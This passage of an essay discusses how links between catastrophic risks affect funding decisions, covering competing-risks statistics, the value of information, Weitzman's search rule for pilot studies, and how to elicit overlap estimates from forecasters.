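Wrongly assuming that risks are independent can cause a large error, even when the data are flawless. In an example from Tsiatis, two diseases are negatively dependent, and 67% of people would survive to age 4 (in arbitrary units) if only the first disease existed. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate that figure as 57% if the dependence were weak and 30% if it were strong.

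With more assumptions, researchers can use data to detect dependence between risks. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) showed that it helps to observe a factor, such as smoking or blood pressure, that changes the risk of each disease by a different amount. If the first disease almost never strikes some group, researchers can learn from that group's deaths how the second behaves by itself. They can then compare the group with everyone else to learn how the two diseases are linked. This works only if the factor varies over a very wide range and changes the death rates in a particular mathematical way, and if the underlying link between the diseases is the same for everybody.

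This method can't measure the links between extinction risks, because no one has a sample of planets. Disasters that people survive are easier to study, because two of them can both happen and leave records. Historians can count whether epidemics were more common during wars, and engineers can check whether the same flood disabled several power stations. Applying such findings to extinction also means assuming that the worst disasters are linked in the same way as smaller ones. Tsiatis thought that a realistic analysis of fatal diseases had to start from the biology. The equivalent for extinction risks is to study how a war would change the work of weapons laboratories or the caution of AI companies.

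### What knowing the links would be worth

A funder who can't measure the links perfectly may still want to pay for a better estimate. In the earlier four-risk example, eliminating A saves 1 point if A overlaps with C and 8.1 if all the risks are independent, while eliminating B saves 5 points in the first case and 3.8 in the second. Suppose the funder can eliminate only one risk and considers the two cases equally likely. They should choose A, which saves 4.6 points on average, compared with 4.4 for B. If they knew which case was true, they would choose B in the first case and A in the second, and save 6.6 points on average, so knowing is worth 2 points.

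It is worth much less to a funder who is already fairly sure:

| Chance that A and C overlap | Better choice without a study | Average points saved | Average with perfect knowledge | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | 7.4 | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| 50% | A | 4.6 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| 90% | B | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0.4 |

Information has value only if it could change the decision. A funder with enough money to eliminate two risks should choose A and C whether or not they overlap, since that pair saves 11 points in one case and 17.1 in the other, so measuring the overlap is worth nothing to this funder. But if each project would prevent only a tenth of the catastrophes it targets, the best pair is B and D with overlap and A and C without. Knowing which case is true would then raise the average saving from about 0.96 points to 1.32.

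Experts in the tournament put the probability of extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Yet both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. Finding out who is right about the probability therefore wouldn't change which risk should get the largest share of that $10,000. It might change how to divide a larger budget. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, superforecasters in the final survey gave the most to nuclear risk and put AI second.

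Anthony Barrett, then research director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, developed a way to value information about catastrophic risks. Economists usually value information in dollars, which requires putting a dollar value on each life saved. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) avoids this by calculating how much less a funder could spend to achieve the same reduction in risk, and illustrates the method with asteroid and comet impacts. In a simple example from his colleague Baum, research shows that a $20 million project can achieve a reduction that would otherwise have cost $25 million. The research is then worth $5 million, even if it cost much less.

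The funder can't know the results of the research in advance, so they have to average over the possibilities. Suppose one project would certainly cost $25 million, and a second would achieve the same reduction in risk for either $20 million or $40 million, with equal probability. Without research, the funder should choose the first, because the second costs $30 million on average. With perfect information, they would pay $20 million half the time and $25 million the other half, or $22.5 million on average, so the research is worth up to $2.5 million.

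The method also works for uncertainty about overlap. If eliminating either A or B would cost $100 million and the odds are even, a funder without a study pays about $22 million for each point of risk removed, compared with about $15 million with perfect knowledge. If the risk removed is proportional to spending, the funder could spend up to 30% of the budget on getting that knowledge and still remove more risk than without it.

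A real study would sometimes be wrong. If it identified the true case 70% of the time, acting on its result would save 5.3 points on average instead of 6.6, and the study would be worth at most 14% of the budget, or $1.4 million for a foundation with $10 million. A study that was right 55% of the time would be worth only about 3% of the budget.

Waiting for the results also reduces the benefit of the funding. If the risk is spread evenly over a century and the funder does nothing else during a five-year study, they lose about 5% of the benefit, so the study that is right 70% of the time is still worthwhile if it is cheap. If half of the century's risk falls in the next ten years, they lose about 25% by waiting five years, and should act on present knowledge instead. Often the funder doesn't have to wait, because they can spend most of the budget on the risk that looks best to fund today and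 a small part on the study.

### Weitzman's rule for deciding what to investigate

A funder may also want to investigate several projects before choosing one. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a general version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher faces several closed boxes, each containing an unknown prize. Opening a box costs money, and the searcher can stop at any time but keeps only the best prize found. For a funder, opening a box could mean paying for a pilot study, and the prize would be the amount of risk that the full programme removes.

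Weitzman's rule gives each box a score, *z*, that solves

*c* = average of max(*x* − *z*, 0)

where *c* is the cost of opening the box and *x* is its uncertain prize. The score is the size of a prize already in hand that would make opening the box just break even. The searcher opens the box with the highest score, then the next, and stops when the best prize so far is larger than every remaining score.

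Suppose each of two pilot studies costs 1 unit. The safe one has a 50% chance of finding a programme worth 10 and otherwise finds nothing. The risky one has a 10% chance of finding a programme worth 20 and otherwise finds nothing. The safe study's score is 8, because half of (10 − 8) is 1, the cost of the study. The risky study's score is 10, because a tenth of (20 − 10) is also 1. The funder should start with the risky study because it has the higher score, although it is worth less by itself. Starting there gives 4.6 units on average after costs, compared with 4.5 for starting with the safe one, because a very good result makes the second study unnecessary and a failure leaves the safe option open.

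This index rule is optimal only if the contents of the boxes are independent. Otherwise, opening one box changes what the searcher should expect from the others. Suppose the risky study can succeed only if the safe one does, perhaps because both rely on the same biological mechanism. Each study has the same chance of success as before, so the scores don't change. But starting with the risky study now gives 4.1 units, while starting with the safe one still gives 4.5, because if the safe study fails, the funder knows not to pay for the risky one.

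Weitzman's rule requires the results of the studies to be independent of one another, even if the catastrophes are linked. Research on linked catastrophes will often break this condition, because evidence that A and C overlap lowers the value of eliminating A and raises the value of eliminating B.

No simple rule is known to be optimal for every kind of correlation. Evangelia Gergatsouli and Christos Tzamos proved a weaker result in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023), for searchers who want to minimise the cost of searching plus the cost of the option they choose. If the searcher updates the scores after each box, the total cost is at most a fixed multiple of that of the best predetermined order, though the multiple is large enough that the rule could still cost several times more than necessary. With only a few pilot studies, a funder does better to write out the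 possible orders and compare them, as in the example.

### Which links to measure

Baum and Barrett propose studying all global catastrophic risks in a single integrated assessment, so that researchers can answer questions about the risks as a whole. Estimating the probability of every combination of risks would be impractical, but a funder making small grants needs only the probability that each risk is the sole cause of a catastrophe. For ten risks, this requires ten estimates of overlap in addition to the risks' marginal probabilities.

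Forecasters could give these estimates directly. For engineered pandemics, an analyst could ask them, "In worlds where a pandemic would end humanity, how likely is it that humanity would have survived everything else?" The answer might be 50% or 90%, which is much easier to state and discuss than a joint probability of 0.03%. Each forecaster should also give the separate probabilities and the total, so that the analyst can check whether that forecaster's answers are consistent.

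No outcome will ever show which forecasters were right, and they may share the same mistakes. The largest estimate of overlap is also likely to be too high, because of the optimizer's curse. But the survey only has to help rank projects whose scores are already close. If one grant removes ten times as much risk per dollar as another, overlap could reverse their order only by cancelling more than nine-tenths of the first grant's value. The funder can tell without a survey that this is unlikely for most pairs of risks.
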